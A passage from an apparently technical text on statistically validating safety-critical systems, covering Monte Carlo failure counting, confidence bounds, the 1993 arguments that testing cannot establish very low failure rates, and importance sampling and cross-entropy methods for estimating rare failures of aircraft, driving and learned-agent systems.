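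Requirements often come as a rate per hour or per mission, so testers have to convert. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, do this for a program that receives $K$ inputs per hour and fails on each with the same probability $p$. The chance of at least one failure in $t$ hours is

$$P(t) = 1 - (1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1 - e^{-pKt}$$

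Suppose a flight-control program handles ten inputs per second and its probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most $10^{-9}$. It receives 360,000 inputs during the flight, so its probability of failing on each input can be at most about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$.

The conversion assumes that the risk is constant over time, which is doubtful for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that safety-related failures of flight-control electronics are most probable at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. They also calculate that at $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one failure. (This works out if each aircraft flies about nine hours a day.) A rate that sounds absurdly strict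 for one flight is therefore much less so for a fleet, especially as each aircraft has many critical systems.

None of these figures accounts for severity. If a failure means any contact between vehicles, the indicator is 1 for both a scraped bumper and a fatal crash. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes rates for several types of crash. Through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million driverless miles and 0.01 with a serious injury or death. To account for severity, a tester can estimate a separate $\mu$ for each severity threshold, or replace the indicator with a severity score and estimate its expected value.

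### Counting failures

The simplest way to estimate $\mu$ is Monte Carlo sampling. The tester draws $N$ independent trajectories, with disturbances from the disturbance model, and takes the fraction that fail:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{f(\tau_i) \ge \gamma\}$$

Each term has expected value $\mu$, so the estimate does too, which is what statisticians mean by unbiased. Its variance follows from the fact that squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. The expected value of the squared indicator is therefore also $\mu$, and the variance of one indicator is $\mu - \mu^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$. The variances of independent runs add up to $N\mu(1-\mu)$, and dividing the sum by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$:

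$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{N}$$

For a rare failure, the error relative to $\mu$ matters more than the absolute error. An error of 0.001 is small if $\mu$ is 0.4 and enormous if $\mu$ is $10^{-6}$. The relative variance, which is the variance of one run's indicator divided by $\mu^2$, is $(1-\mu)/\mu$. Dividing by $N$ and taking the square root gives the relative error:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{\mu N}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mu N}}$$

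The expected number of failures is $\mu N$, so the precision depends on how many failures the tester sees. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and halving the error requires four times as many. The table below shows the number of runs needed for a 10% error and how long they would take on one machine at 47 seconds per run, the average for the truck simulations.

| Failure probability | Runs for 10% relative error | Time at 47 seconds per run |
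|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (textbook driver model) | 150 | 2 hours |
| $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$ (ACAS X prototype) | 590,000 | 10 months |
| $2.98 \times 10^{-6}$ (five sensor readings) | 34 million | 50 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | $10^{11}$ | 150,000 years |

The runs can be done in parallel, but even 1,000 machines would need 150 years for the last row. Delecki and colleagues mention billions of runs for a failure probability of $10^{-9}$, which is roughly the number needed to see a few failures.

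Monte Carlo sampling has several advantages when failures are not too rare. For a given failure probability, its error does not depend on the number of steps or disturbances, so a system with 1,200 random inputs per run needs no more runs than one with five. The method only needs a label for each run, and every failure mode appears in its true proportion. The estimate of $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$ for ACAS X came from almost six million encounters, which included about 1,000 near collisions, so its relative error is about 3%. When a simulator is fast enough to run that many encounters, there is little reason to use a more complicated method.

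With too few runs, the estimate is misleading even though it is unbiased. Suppose a tester runs the five-reading system 100,000 times. There is a 74% chance that no run fails, which makes the estimate zero. Otherwise the estimate is at least $10^{-5}$, more than three times the true value. These errors balance on average, but no single test can give an estimate close to the true value. When no run fails, putting $\hat{\mu}$ into the variance formula does not reveal the problem, because an estimate of zero gives a variance of zero.

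### What a test without failures shows

A test with no failures does put an upper limit on $\mu$. The chance of no failures in $N$ independent runs is $(1-\mu)^N$, which shrinks as $\mu$ grows. The 95% upper limit is the value $\mu_0$ at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-\mu_0)^N = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\mu_0)} \approx \frac{3}{\mu_0}$$

For a limit of $10^{-4}$, the exact number of runs needed is 29,956. The approximation can also be used to get a limit from a number of runs. The 2,000 truck simulations with random errors and no collisions give an upper limit of about $3/2{,}000$, or 0.15%, so they are compatible with a truck that collides in one of every thousand such cut-ins.

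The 95% describes the test procedure. If $\mu$ is $10^{-4}$ or more, a test of 29,956 runs has at most a 5% chance of finding no failures. The probability that $\mu$ is below $10^{-4}$ also depends on how plausible different values of $\mu$ were before the test, so it need not be 95%.

Corso and colleagues give a different bound for the same situation, based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded quantities. In the notation used here it is

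$$\Pr[\mu \ge \mu_0] \le 2e^{-2N\mu_0^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with $\mu_0 = 10^{-4}$ gives about 184 million runs, some 6,000 times as many as the exact calculation. The number is so large because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any quantity between 0 and 1, including one with a variance of 1/4, while the indicator of a failure with probability $10^{-4}$ has a variance of about $10^{-4}$. A system with that failure probability would fail about 18,400 times in 184 million runs, so a test of that length with no failures would be evidence for a far lower limit. A tester who planned a campaign with this bound would conclude that a feasible test was impractical. The formula is also loosely written, since Hoeffding's inequality concerns the probability of the data for a fixed $\mu$, not the probability that $\mu$ has some value.

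Failures raise the number of runs needed, though less than one might expect:

| Failures observed | 95% upper limit on $\mu$ | Runs for a limit of $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.00/N$ | 30,000 |
| 1 | $4.74/N$ | 47,400 |
| 2 | $6.30/N$ | 63,000 |
| 3 | $7.75/N$ | 77,500 |

The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the limit looks good enough raises the chance of passing a bad system above 5%.

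### Deciding whether a system meets a requirement

A hypothesis test turns the count into a decision to accept or reject a system. The null hypothesis is usually that $\mu$ is below the required limit, and the alternative is that it is at or above the limit. Butler and Finelli use the engineering terms "producer's risk" for the chance of rejecting a good system and "consumer's risk" for the chance of accepting a bad one.

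Accepting a system only if it survives 29,956 runs without a failure keeps the consumer's risk at 5% for a limit of $10^{-4}$. But the producer's risk is high, since a system with $\mu = 10^{-5}$, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once and being rejected. Increasing the number of runs to about 47,400 and allowing one failure cuts this chance to 8% while keeping the consumer's risk the same.

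A Bayesian analysis instead describes what a person should believe about $\mu$ after the test. It starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses beliefs before the test, and updates it with the results. The convenient choice for a failure probability is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. After $k$ failures in $N$ runs, the updated distribution is

$$\mu \mid \text{data} \;\sim\; \mathrm{Beta}(a + k,\; b + N - k)$$

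With $a = b = 1$, every value of $\mu$ is equally plausible before any runs. After $N$ runs without a failure, the probability that $\mu$ exceeds $\mu_0$ is $(1-\mu_0)^{N+1}$. Reaching a 95% probability that $\mu$ is at most $10^{-4}$ therefore takes 29,955 failure-free runs, one fewer than the earlier method needed for 95% confidence, which is not a probability about $\mu$.

Corso and colleagues write that one benefit of the Bayesian approach is that it can use earlier estimates. This can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. A prior with $a = 1$ and $b = 20{,}001$ has the same effect as 20,000 failure-free runs, and leaves only 9,955 to do. But someone has to justify giving the prior as much weight as 20,000 actual runs.

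### Required rates and observed rates

The best-known requirement, from civil aviation, is fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour, excluding software faults. Littlewood and Strigini quote it from a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular. Showing this at 95% confidence by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also mention a limit of $10^{-12}$ per hour for a processor for urban trains.

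Protection systems that act only in an emergency have limits on the probability of failure per demand, meaning each time the system has to act. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to meet a limit of $10^{-9}$ per demand. The limit for Sizewell B, a reactor from about 20 years earlier, was $10^{-7}$.

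Some developers already use estimated failure probabilities in certification. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) estimated how often a neural network for an autonomous cargo aircraft fails to detect a runway, to supplement the FAA's certification process. The problem had two inputs, the approach angle and the distance to the runway, which made it much easier than estimating the risk of a whole flight.

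Driving has a less demanding benchmark, because human drivers crash fairly often. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 55 crashes. That works out to about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

Road driving is Monte Carlo sampling with real disturbances, so it avoids errors from a disturbance model, but the failure rate is estimated with the same arithmetic. Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.011 per million miles, with a 95% interval from about 0.002 to 0.032. The upper end is 14 times the lower, but the whole interval is far below the human rate of 0.21. Driving 14 million miles without a serious crash would have been enough to put the upper limit below the human rate.

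More common events give tighter estimates. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles. That is about 64 crashes, which gives a relative error of about 12%.

These rates hold for the places where the cars have driven. Waymo uses human crash rates on surface streets, excluding freeways, and adjusts them to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are concerned that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads.

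A comparison with aviation can only be rough, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and the aviation limit concerns equipment failures. At an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's rate of serious crashes would be about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, some 200 times the aviation limit. Even a low rate produces crashes when a fleet drives enough miles. An earlier update from Waymo reported over 4 million miles of driving a week, which at the same crash rate means about two serious crashes a year.

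### The argument that testing cannot establish very low rates

In 1993, two papers argued that no practical amount of testing could show that software meets requirements like a failure probability of $10^{-9}$. Butler and Finelli, of NASA, began with the ordinary method of running copies of a system until one fails. A system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour flight runs for an average of $10^{10}$ hours, or over a million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate.

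They then considered whether faster testing could help. If a test input takes 0.1 seconds to process, a system that receives only one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing, because a mission contains so few inputs. But a flight-control program receives at least ten inputs a second, and nobody can change that rate. Systems that receive inputs less often also tend to do more work on each one, and the tester needs time to check whether each output was right.

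Another idea is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, removing six faults reduced the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these figures and assumed that it would continue. They calculated that the program would reach the required level after 23 faults were removed, but that the last of these would take 340,000 years to appear.

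Redundancy looks more promising, but it depends on failures being independent. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in $10^{12}$. A tester could measure the first rate and calculate the second. But the failures may not be independent, because different programmers may make the same mistake or mishandle the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, in which versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring how often versions of a highly reliable program fail together would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate of the whole system.

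Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program's failure rate and has watched it run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. The probability that it survives another $t$ hours is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives a probability of one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000 hours. To have an even chance of lasting another $10^9$ hours, it must first run for $10^9$ hours without a failure.

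Prior beliefs can make up the difference, but they must then supply nearly all of the confidence. In the simplest version of their model with prior knowledge, a failure-free test raises the median time to the next failure by exactly the length of the test. An engineer who wants a median of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test must believe before the test that the median is 999,000 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence could support such a strong belief. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its past projects, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in ten projects, the next project still has a 1 in 12 chance of failure. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They thought that combining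 several kinds of evidence would help only slightly.

### Replies to the argument

One response is to accept the limit and certify software on other grounds. The aviation guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini discuss call for good engineering practice and set no numerical limit for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice does not guarantee such a low failure rate. The industrial standard IEC 61508, as described in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, does recommend testing with random inputs, most strongly for the most critical software, but it also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

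Engineers can also design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. British guidelines for nuclear plants told designers never to assume a failure probability below $10^{-4}$ per demand for safety-critical software, which leads designers to add separate backup mechanisms. Testing can realistically show that software meets this limit, because it takes about 30,000 failure-free demands.

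Some engineers reject any use of probabilities for design faults because they think the numbers cannot be obtained and that asking for them encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini replied in a 2011 article that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. For example, choosing between certification methods means judging which one makes accidents less frequent, which is a question about probability.

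They also conceded that computers had become fast and cheap enough to simulate very long tests, but thought that this made other doubts more important. The test software may contain errors, or the oracle, the program that decides whether each run was a failure, may miss some failures. If the oracle cannot recognise a certain kind of failure, a billion more runs will not reveal it. More runs also cannot correct errors in the disturbance model, because they only give a more precise answer for the wrong conditions. Littlewood and Strigini denied having set any universal limit, such as the $10^{-4}$ that others had attributed to them. The lowest failure rate that testers can establish depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect.

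The 1993 calculations also assume that test inputs occur as often as they do in operation. In a simulator, a tester can draw large sensor errors far more often than they really occur and correct the estimate afterwards, so the number of runs need not grow in proportion to $1/\mu$. This works best when inputs similar to those that cause a failure produce near misses. A truck that collides after several large position errors comes close to colliding after slightly smaller ones, so a method can search for the collision step by step. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software often fails on specific combinations of events, with no gradual build-up of stress beforehand. If only one combination of inputs triggers a fault and every neighbouring combination works perfectly, the scores can't guide the search, and finding the fault still takes about as many runs as counting would.

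## Importance sampling over whole disturbance sequences

Importance sampling can need far fewer runs than counting because it draws the disturbances from a proposal $q$ that makes failures common, then weights each failing run to correct for the change. The simplest versions treat a run's disturbances as one long list, and $q(x_{1:T})$ is the probability or density of that list under the proposal.

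### The weighted estimator

The importance weight of a trajectory is the ratio of its densities under the disturbance model and the proposal:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)} = \frac{p(x_{1:T})}{q(x_{1:T})}$$

The second equality holds because the tester replaces only the distribution of the disturbances. The system and the rest of the simulator respond to any given disturbance as before, so their densities appear in both $p(\tau)$ and $q(\tau)$ and cancel. The tester therefore has to know how likely a sensor error is, but not how likely the driving program is to brake, so the method works for black boxes.

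To get the estimate, the tester draws $N$ runs from $q$, adds up the weights of those that fail, and divides the total by $N$:

$$\hat{\mu}_q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,f(\tau_i)\ge\gamma} w(\tau_i)$$

A safe run contributes zero. Writing out the expected value of one run's contribution shows that the estimate is unbiased:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\big[w(\tau)\,\mathbb{1}\{f(\tau)\ge\gamma\}\big] = \int \mathbb{1}\{f(\tau)\ge\gamma\}\,\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\,q(\tau)\,d\tau = \mu$$

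The two factors of $q$ cancel only where $q$ is above zero, so the proposal must be able to produce every failure that can happen in operation. It can leave out safe runs because their indicator is zero. In the example with five sensor readings, all eight failing sequences have a dropout at the third reading, so a proposal that always drops the third reading gives unbiased estimates. A proposal that always drops the first reading never produces 01110 or 00111, and its estimates average $1.01 \times 10^{-6}$, about a third of the true value.

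Now suppose the tester raises the dropout rate from 0.01 to 0.5 for every reading. All 32 sequences become equally likely, and the weight of each is 32 times its probability in operation:

| Failing sequences | Share of runs under the proposal | Weight of each run | Contribution to $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dropouts (three sequences) | 9.4% | $3.14 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.94 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 4 dropouts (four sequences) | 12.5% | $3.17 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.96 \times 10^{-8}$ |
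| 5 dropouts (one sequence) | 3.1% | $3.2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $10^{-10}$ |

A quarter of the runs fail, and the contributions add up to $2.98 \times 10^{-6}$, as they should. The relative variance of one run's contribution is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_q\big[w^2\,\mathbb{1}\{f\ge\gamma\}\big]}{\mu^2} - 1$$

For a dropout rate of 0.5, this comes to about 9.4, so about 940 runs give a relative error of 10%, whereas counting needs 34 million runs for the same error.

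### The best possible proposal

The variance is zero when the proposal is the failure distribution, $q^*(\tau) = \mathbb{1}\{f(\tau)\ge\gamma\}\,p(\tau)/\mu$. Every run then fails and has weight $p/q^* = \mu$, so a single run gives the exact answer.

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, point out that the tester cannot use this proposal directly because its density contains $\mu$, which the tester is trying to estimate. Some algorithms can draw samples from the failure distribution without knowing $\mu$, but the weights of those samples would still depend on it. In practice, the tester looks for a distribution that resembles $q^*$ and has a density they can calculate.

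Some departures from $q^*$ increase the variance much more than others. Since $w/\mu = q^*/q$ for a failing run, the relative variance equals the average of $q^*/q$ over the failure distribution, minus 1. If half the proposal's runs are safe but it otherwise matches $q^*$, the relative variance is 1, and 100 runs give a 10% error. If it samples a third of the failures a thousand times too rarely, the relative variance is over 330. It is therefore better for a proposal to be too broad than too narrow.

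### Long runs make the weights uneven

The weight of a run is a product with one factor per step, so small changes at each step compound. Suppose the sensor system takes 200 readings and the tester raises the dropout rate from 0.01 to only 0.05. Each dropout multiplies the weight by $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$, and each reading that arrives multiplies it by $0.99/0.95 \approx 1.042$. The average factor is 1, but the average squared factor is

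$$\frac{0.01^2}{0.05} + \frac{0.99^2}{0.95} \approx 1.0337$$

Over five readings this gives a mean square weight of only 1.18. Over 200 readings it gives $1.0337^{200}$, or about 750.

Under the proposal, a typical run has ten dropouts and a weight of 0.00026. The average weight is still 1, so a few runs must have very large weights. A run with two dropouts, which is typical in operation, has a weight of 141. Only one run in 430 has two dropouts or fewer, but these runs carry 68% of the total weight on average. Statisticians call this problem weight degeneracy.

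The effective sample size measures how bad it is:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals $N$ when all weights are equal and 1 when a single run has all the weight. In the example it is roughly $N/750$, so 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 13 equally weighted ones. For a failure probability, it makes more sense to include only the failing runs, because the safe ones contribute nothing to the estimate. The result is an effective number of failures, and the relative error is roughly one over its square root, as with counting. With five readings and a rate of 0.5, about 235 of 940 runs fail, but their unequal weights make them equivalent to only about 90 equally weighted failures.

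Uneven weights can make importance sampling worse than counting. If the 200-reading system fails after three consecutive dropouts, its failure probability is $1.96 \times 10^{-4}$, and counting has a relative variance of about 5,100. Raising the dropout rate to 0.05 makes failures about 120 times as common, but it also raises the relative variance to about 28,000, so the tester needs over five times as many runs for the same precision.

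### Missed failures, defensive mixtures and clipped weights

The effective sample size can be high even when the estimate is badly wrong, because the tester calculates it only from the runs the proposal produced. Suppose a search of the five-reading system has found only the failure 11100. The tester builds a proposal around it, with a dropout rate of 0.9 for the first three readings and the original 0.01 for the last two. Every run in which the first three readings drop out then has the same weight, $1.37 \times 10^{-6}$. In a test of 100 runs, about 73 fail this way. The apparent relative error is 6%, but the estimate is about $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$, a third of the true value.

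This happens in 92% of such tests. The other 8% contain another failure, usually 01110 with a weight of about 0.0012, and that one run raises the estimate to more than four times the true value. The true relative variance is about 120,000. This problem is called mode collapse, and it can't be detected from the weights until the proposal draws one of the missing failures.

A defensive mixture reduces the danger by drawing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the runs from a second, safer distribution $q_0$:

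$$q_{\text{def}}(\tau) = (1-\varepsilon)\,q(\tau) + \varepsilon\,q_0(\tau)$$

If $q_0$ is the disturbance model, no weight can exceed $1/\varepsilon$, and the relative variance is at most $1/(\varepsilon\mu)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the tester needs at most ten times as many runs as counting would. This bound is little help when counting would take 50 years. A broad $q_0$ can help far more. In the example with the missed failures, drawing 10% of the runs with a dropout rate of 0.5 reduces the relative variance from 120,000 to about 62. But in long runs, a distribution that is broad at every step almost never produces a realistic sequence.

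Another remedy is to clip the weights, replacing $w$ with $\min(w, c)$ for some limit $c$. In the 200-reading example with a dropout rate of 0.05, clipping at 1 reduces the variance by a factor of about 15 but makes the estimate 36% too low on average. Clipping can only reduce weights, so any bias it introduces makes the system look safer than it is. A minimum check for this bias is to raise $c$ and see whether the estimate rises.

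### The cross-entropy method

Testers rarely know in advance which proposal to use, and the cross-entropy method learns one from simulations. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, describe it as an adaptive form of importance sampling. The tester picks a family of distributions $q_\theta$, such as all Gaussians, and looks for the member closest to the failure distribution. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

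$$D(q^* \,\|\, q_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q^*}\big[\log q^*(\tau) - \log q_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. It is large if $q_\theta$ gives little probability to runs that are common among failures, which is the more harmful kind of mistake.

Only the second logarithm depends on $\theta$, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average of $\log q_\theta(\tau)$ over the failure distribution. By the definition of $q^*$, that average is

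$$\frac{1}{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\tau)\ge\gamma\}\,\log q_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The unknown $\mu$ is now just a constant factor, and the same $\theta$ is best whatever its value. The tester can therefore find the best member of the family without knowing the failure probability. The remaining expectation is under $p$, but importance weights make it possible to estimate it from runs of the current proposal $q_{\theta_k}$:

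$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i} w_i\,\mathbb{1}\{f(\tau_i)\ge\gamma_k\}\,\log q_\theta(\tau_i)$$

This is weighted maximum likelihood. It fits a distribution to the failing runs, counting each run in proportion to its weight. For a constant dropout rate, the solution is the weighted share of readings that dropped out in those runs. For a Gaussian, it is the weighted mean and covariance.

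The formula has $\gamma_k$ in place of $\gamma$ because the first batch usually contains no failures to fit. The method starts with an easier threshold and tightens it:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, starting with the disturbance model.
2. Set $\gamma_k$ to the score that the best fraction $\rho$ of the runs reached, or to $\gamma$ if that is lower.
3. Fit a new proposal to the runs that scored at least $\gamma_k$, using their weights.
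4. Repeat until a fit has used the real threshold $\gamma$. Then draw new runs from the final proposal and calculate the weighted estimate from them.

O'Kelly and colleagues usually choose $\rho$ between 0.01 and 0.2. A small $\rho$ moves the proposal towards failure faster but leaves fewer runs for the fit, so the batches have to be larger.

In the five-reading example with $\rho = 0.01$ and large batches, the first threshold is a score of 1, because at the original dropout rate 4.9% of runs have at least one dropout and only 0.04% have two in a row. In runs that reach this threshold, 20% of readings drop out on average, so the new rate is 0.20. At that rate 2.2% of runs fail, so the threshold moves straight to 3. The next fit gives a rate of 0.60, because almost all failures in operation have three dropouts in five readings. With $\rho = 0.1$, the first threshold would be zero, because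 more than 90% of runs have no dropouts. The proposal would then be fitted to all the runs, which would return the original rate, and the method would make no progress.

The relative variance at a rate of 0.60 is about 8.4, hardly better than the 9.4 at a rate of 0.5, which needed no learning. The improvement is small because the family uses the same rate for every reading. At 0.60, 39% of runs fail, but only 10% of runs are one of the three sequences that make up nearly all of $\mu$. Most of the other failures have four or five dropouts and almost no weight.

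With a larger proposal family that gives each reading its own dropout rate, the cross-entropy solution is 0.34, 0.67, 1, 0.67 and 0.34, and the relative variance falls to 3.9. These rates still cannot account for a dropout mattering more when the previous reading also dropped out. That requires a proposal that depends on the state.

A constant rate is more limiting over 200 readings. A failing run typically has three dropouts in a row and about two others elsewhere, so the fitted rate is only about 0.025. The relative variance is then about 2,000, compared with 5,100 for counting, whereas with five readings the same method reduced the number of runs by a factor of 40,000. In *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, Chan and Kroese note that in some high-dimensional problems the weights degenerate enough to make the final estimate unreliable, and they propose a variant to avoid this.

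### Aircraft encounters and highway traffic

Kim and Kochenderfer applied the cross-entropy method to aircraft collision risk in 2016. In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues used it on a much larger problem, a simulation of six cars, including the one under test, on a two-kilometre stretch of California highway.

The random inputs were the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 weights of a neural network that drove the other cars. O'Kelly and colleagues had trained several such networks to imitate recorded human drivers, and the disturbance model described the variation among them. The score was based on the shortest time to collision during a run. The search could move the mean of each network weight by at most 0.01, a limit meant to keep the importance weights stable and the drivers realistic.

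The learned proposal boxed in the car under test and made the vehicles behind it 20% faster. It produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as the disturbance model, a modest gain compared with the toy example. For a driving program that relied on laser sensors, at the strictest threshold, the results were:

| Method | Runs in the estimate | Estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, long test | 1,300,000 | $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$ | 25% |
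| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | $1.98 \times 10^{-5}$ | 45% |
| Counting | 100,000 | $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 71% |

The comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs, in 100 batches of 5,000, used to learn this proposal. If the tester had used all 600,000 runs for counting, the relative error would have been about 37%, so the cross-entropy method was not worth the effort here. It did better with a second driving program that used camera images and took about 15 times as long to simulate. After 20,000 runs of learning, 50,000 more gave a relative error of 31%, compared with 41% for counting with 50,000 runs.

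At one of the less strict thresholds, the cross-entropy estimate may be too low. It was $1.08 \times 10^{-3}$, about 2.5 standard errors below the long count's $1.33 \times 10^{-3}$. The gap could be due to chance, but a proposal that rarely produces some kinds of dangerous event would also make the estimate too low.

### Learning to predict failures

The cross-entropy method needs a score that shows which safe runs came close to failing. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) considers agents for which the tester learns only whether a run failed. In one of its two problems, a simulated humanoid has to stay standing, and the trained agent falls about once in 110,000 runs. The tester controls only the starting conditions $x$, here the initial joint positions, and everything afterwards is random.

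The same start can therefore lead to a failure in one run and not in the next, which changes the best proposal. Let $h(x)$ be the probability of failure from start $x$. The mean square contribution of a run is then

$$\int \frac{p(x)^2\,h(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$$

and the proposal that minimises it is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{h(x)}$$

If $h(x)$ is always 0 or 1, it equals its square root, so this distribution is again the failure distribution. According to Cao and Choe, the formula for simulators without hidden randomness dates from the 1950s, and the one for random simulators is much more recent.

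Without the square root, the formula can do no better than counting. Suppose one start in a hundred is on an icy road, where the car crashes 4% of the time, and that on dry roads it crashes once in 10,000 runs. The formula puts 17% of the tests on ice, and the relative variance is about 570. Choosing starts in proportion to $p(x)\,h(x)$, which is how often they lead to crashes, would put 80% of the tests on ice, but the relative variance would be about 2,000, exactly the same as for counting. The occasional crash on a dry road would have a large enough weight to cancel the whole gain from testing more on ice. The variance is the same as for counting whenever every start has some chance of failure.

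Since $h$ is unknown, Uesato and colleagues train a neural network to predict it. The final agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they use failures of earlier versions from partway through training, which fail much more often and whose failures the developers have already recorded. The network receives the starting conditions and the agent's stage of training, and learns which starts are difficult. It need not get the overall failure rate right, because multiplying all its predictions by a constant leaves the proposal unchanged.

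The program draws a start from $p$ and keeps it with probability $\sqrt{\hat{h}(x)}$, where $\hat{h}$ is the network's prediction. If it keeps the start, it runs the real agent from there and weights any failure by $1/\sqrt{\hat{h}(x)}$ times a constant. The program estimates this constant by averaging $\sqrt{\hat{h}}$ over many starts drawn from $p$, which requires no simulation. Poor predictions raise the variance but don't bias the estimate, provided $\hat{h}$ is never zero for a start that can fail.

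Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs each method needed to get within a factor of three of the true failure probability in 95% of tests:

| Problem | Counting | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving, collision with a wall | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid, fall | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The estimates were checked against failure rates counted over very many runs, 20 million for the humanoid, which is better evidence of their accuracy than a small apparent error would be. Another test compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. Of these, 36 never failed during the counting test, so counting could not tell them apart. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by counting.

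The main assumption is that weaker versions fail in similar ways to the final one. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new kind, the network may predict a low failure probability for the starts that lead to the new failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate would then often be too low. They suggest also running an ordinary count and using its result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the computation.

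Moss and colleagues also learn to predict failures, but from far fewer runs of the system. They use Bayesian optimisation, and their surrogate, a cheap stand-in for the real system, is a Gaussian process with its output squeezed between 0 and 1. At every point it gives a predicted failure probability $\hat{h}(x)$ and an uncertainty $\hat{\sigma}(x)$. In each round, three rules called acquisition functions choose where to run the real system next:

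- **Exploration** picks the point with the largest $\hat{\sigma}(x)\,p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}$, where the surrogate is unsure and the conditions are likely. As the round number $t$ grows, the exponent shrinks and unlikely conditions get more attention. The constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly.
- **Boundary refinement** replaces $\hat{\sigma}(x)$ with $\hat{h}(x)\,(1-\hat{h}(x)) + 0.1\,\hat{\sigma}(x)$. The first term is largest where $\hat{h} = 0.5$, on the predicted border between failures and safe runs.
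- **Failure sampling** draws a point from $p$ restricted to the region where the surrogate predicts a failure, with some allowance for its uncertainty.

Moss and colleagues test a runway-detection neural network, using a simulator to turn each approach angle and distance into an image. They report more accurate estimates with orders of magnitude fewer runs. But the final importance sampling uses the surrogate, not the real network. If the surrogate misses a small failure region, drawing more samples from it will not correct the estimate. The method of Uesato and colleagues instead runs the real agent every time.

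Both approaches work best when a few parameters largely determine whether a run fails. Two inputs are easy to cover with test points, but with 1,200 inputs per run the predictor would have to learn how they combine. The time to fit a Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of runs. If the tester instead controls only the start and leaves the noise random, $h(x)$ may be nearly the same for every start, in which case choosing among them helps little.

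### Several proposals at once

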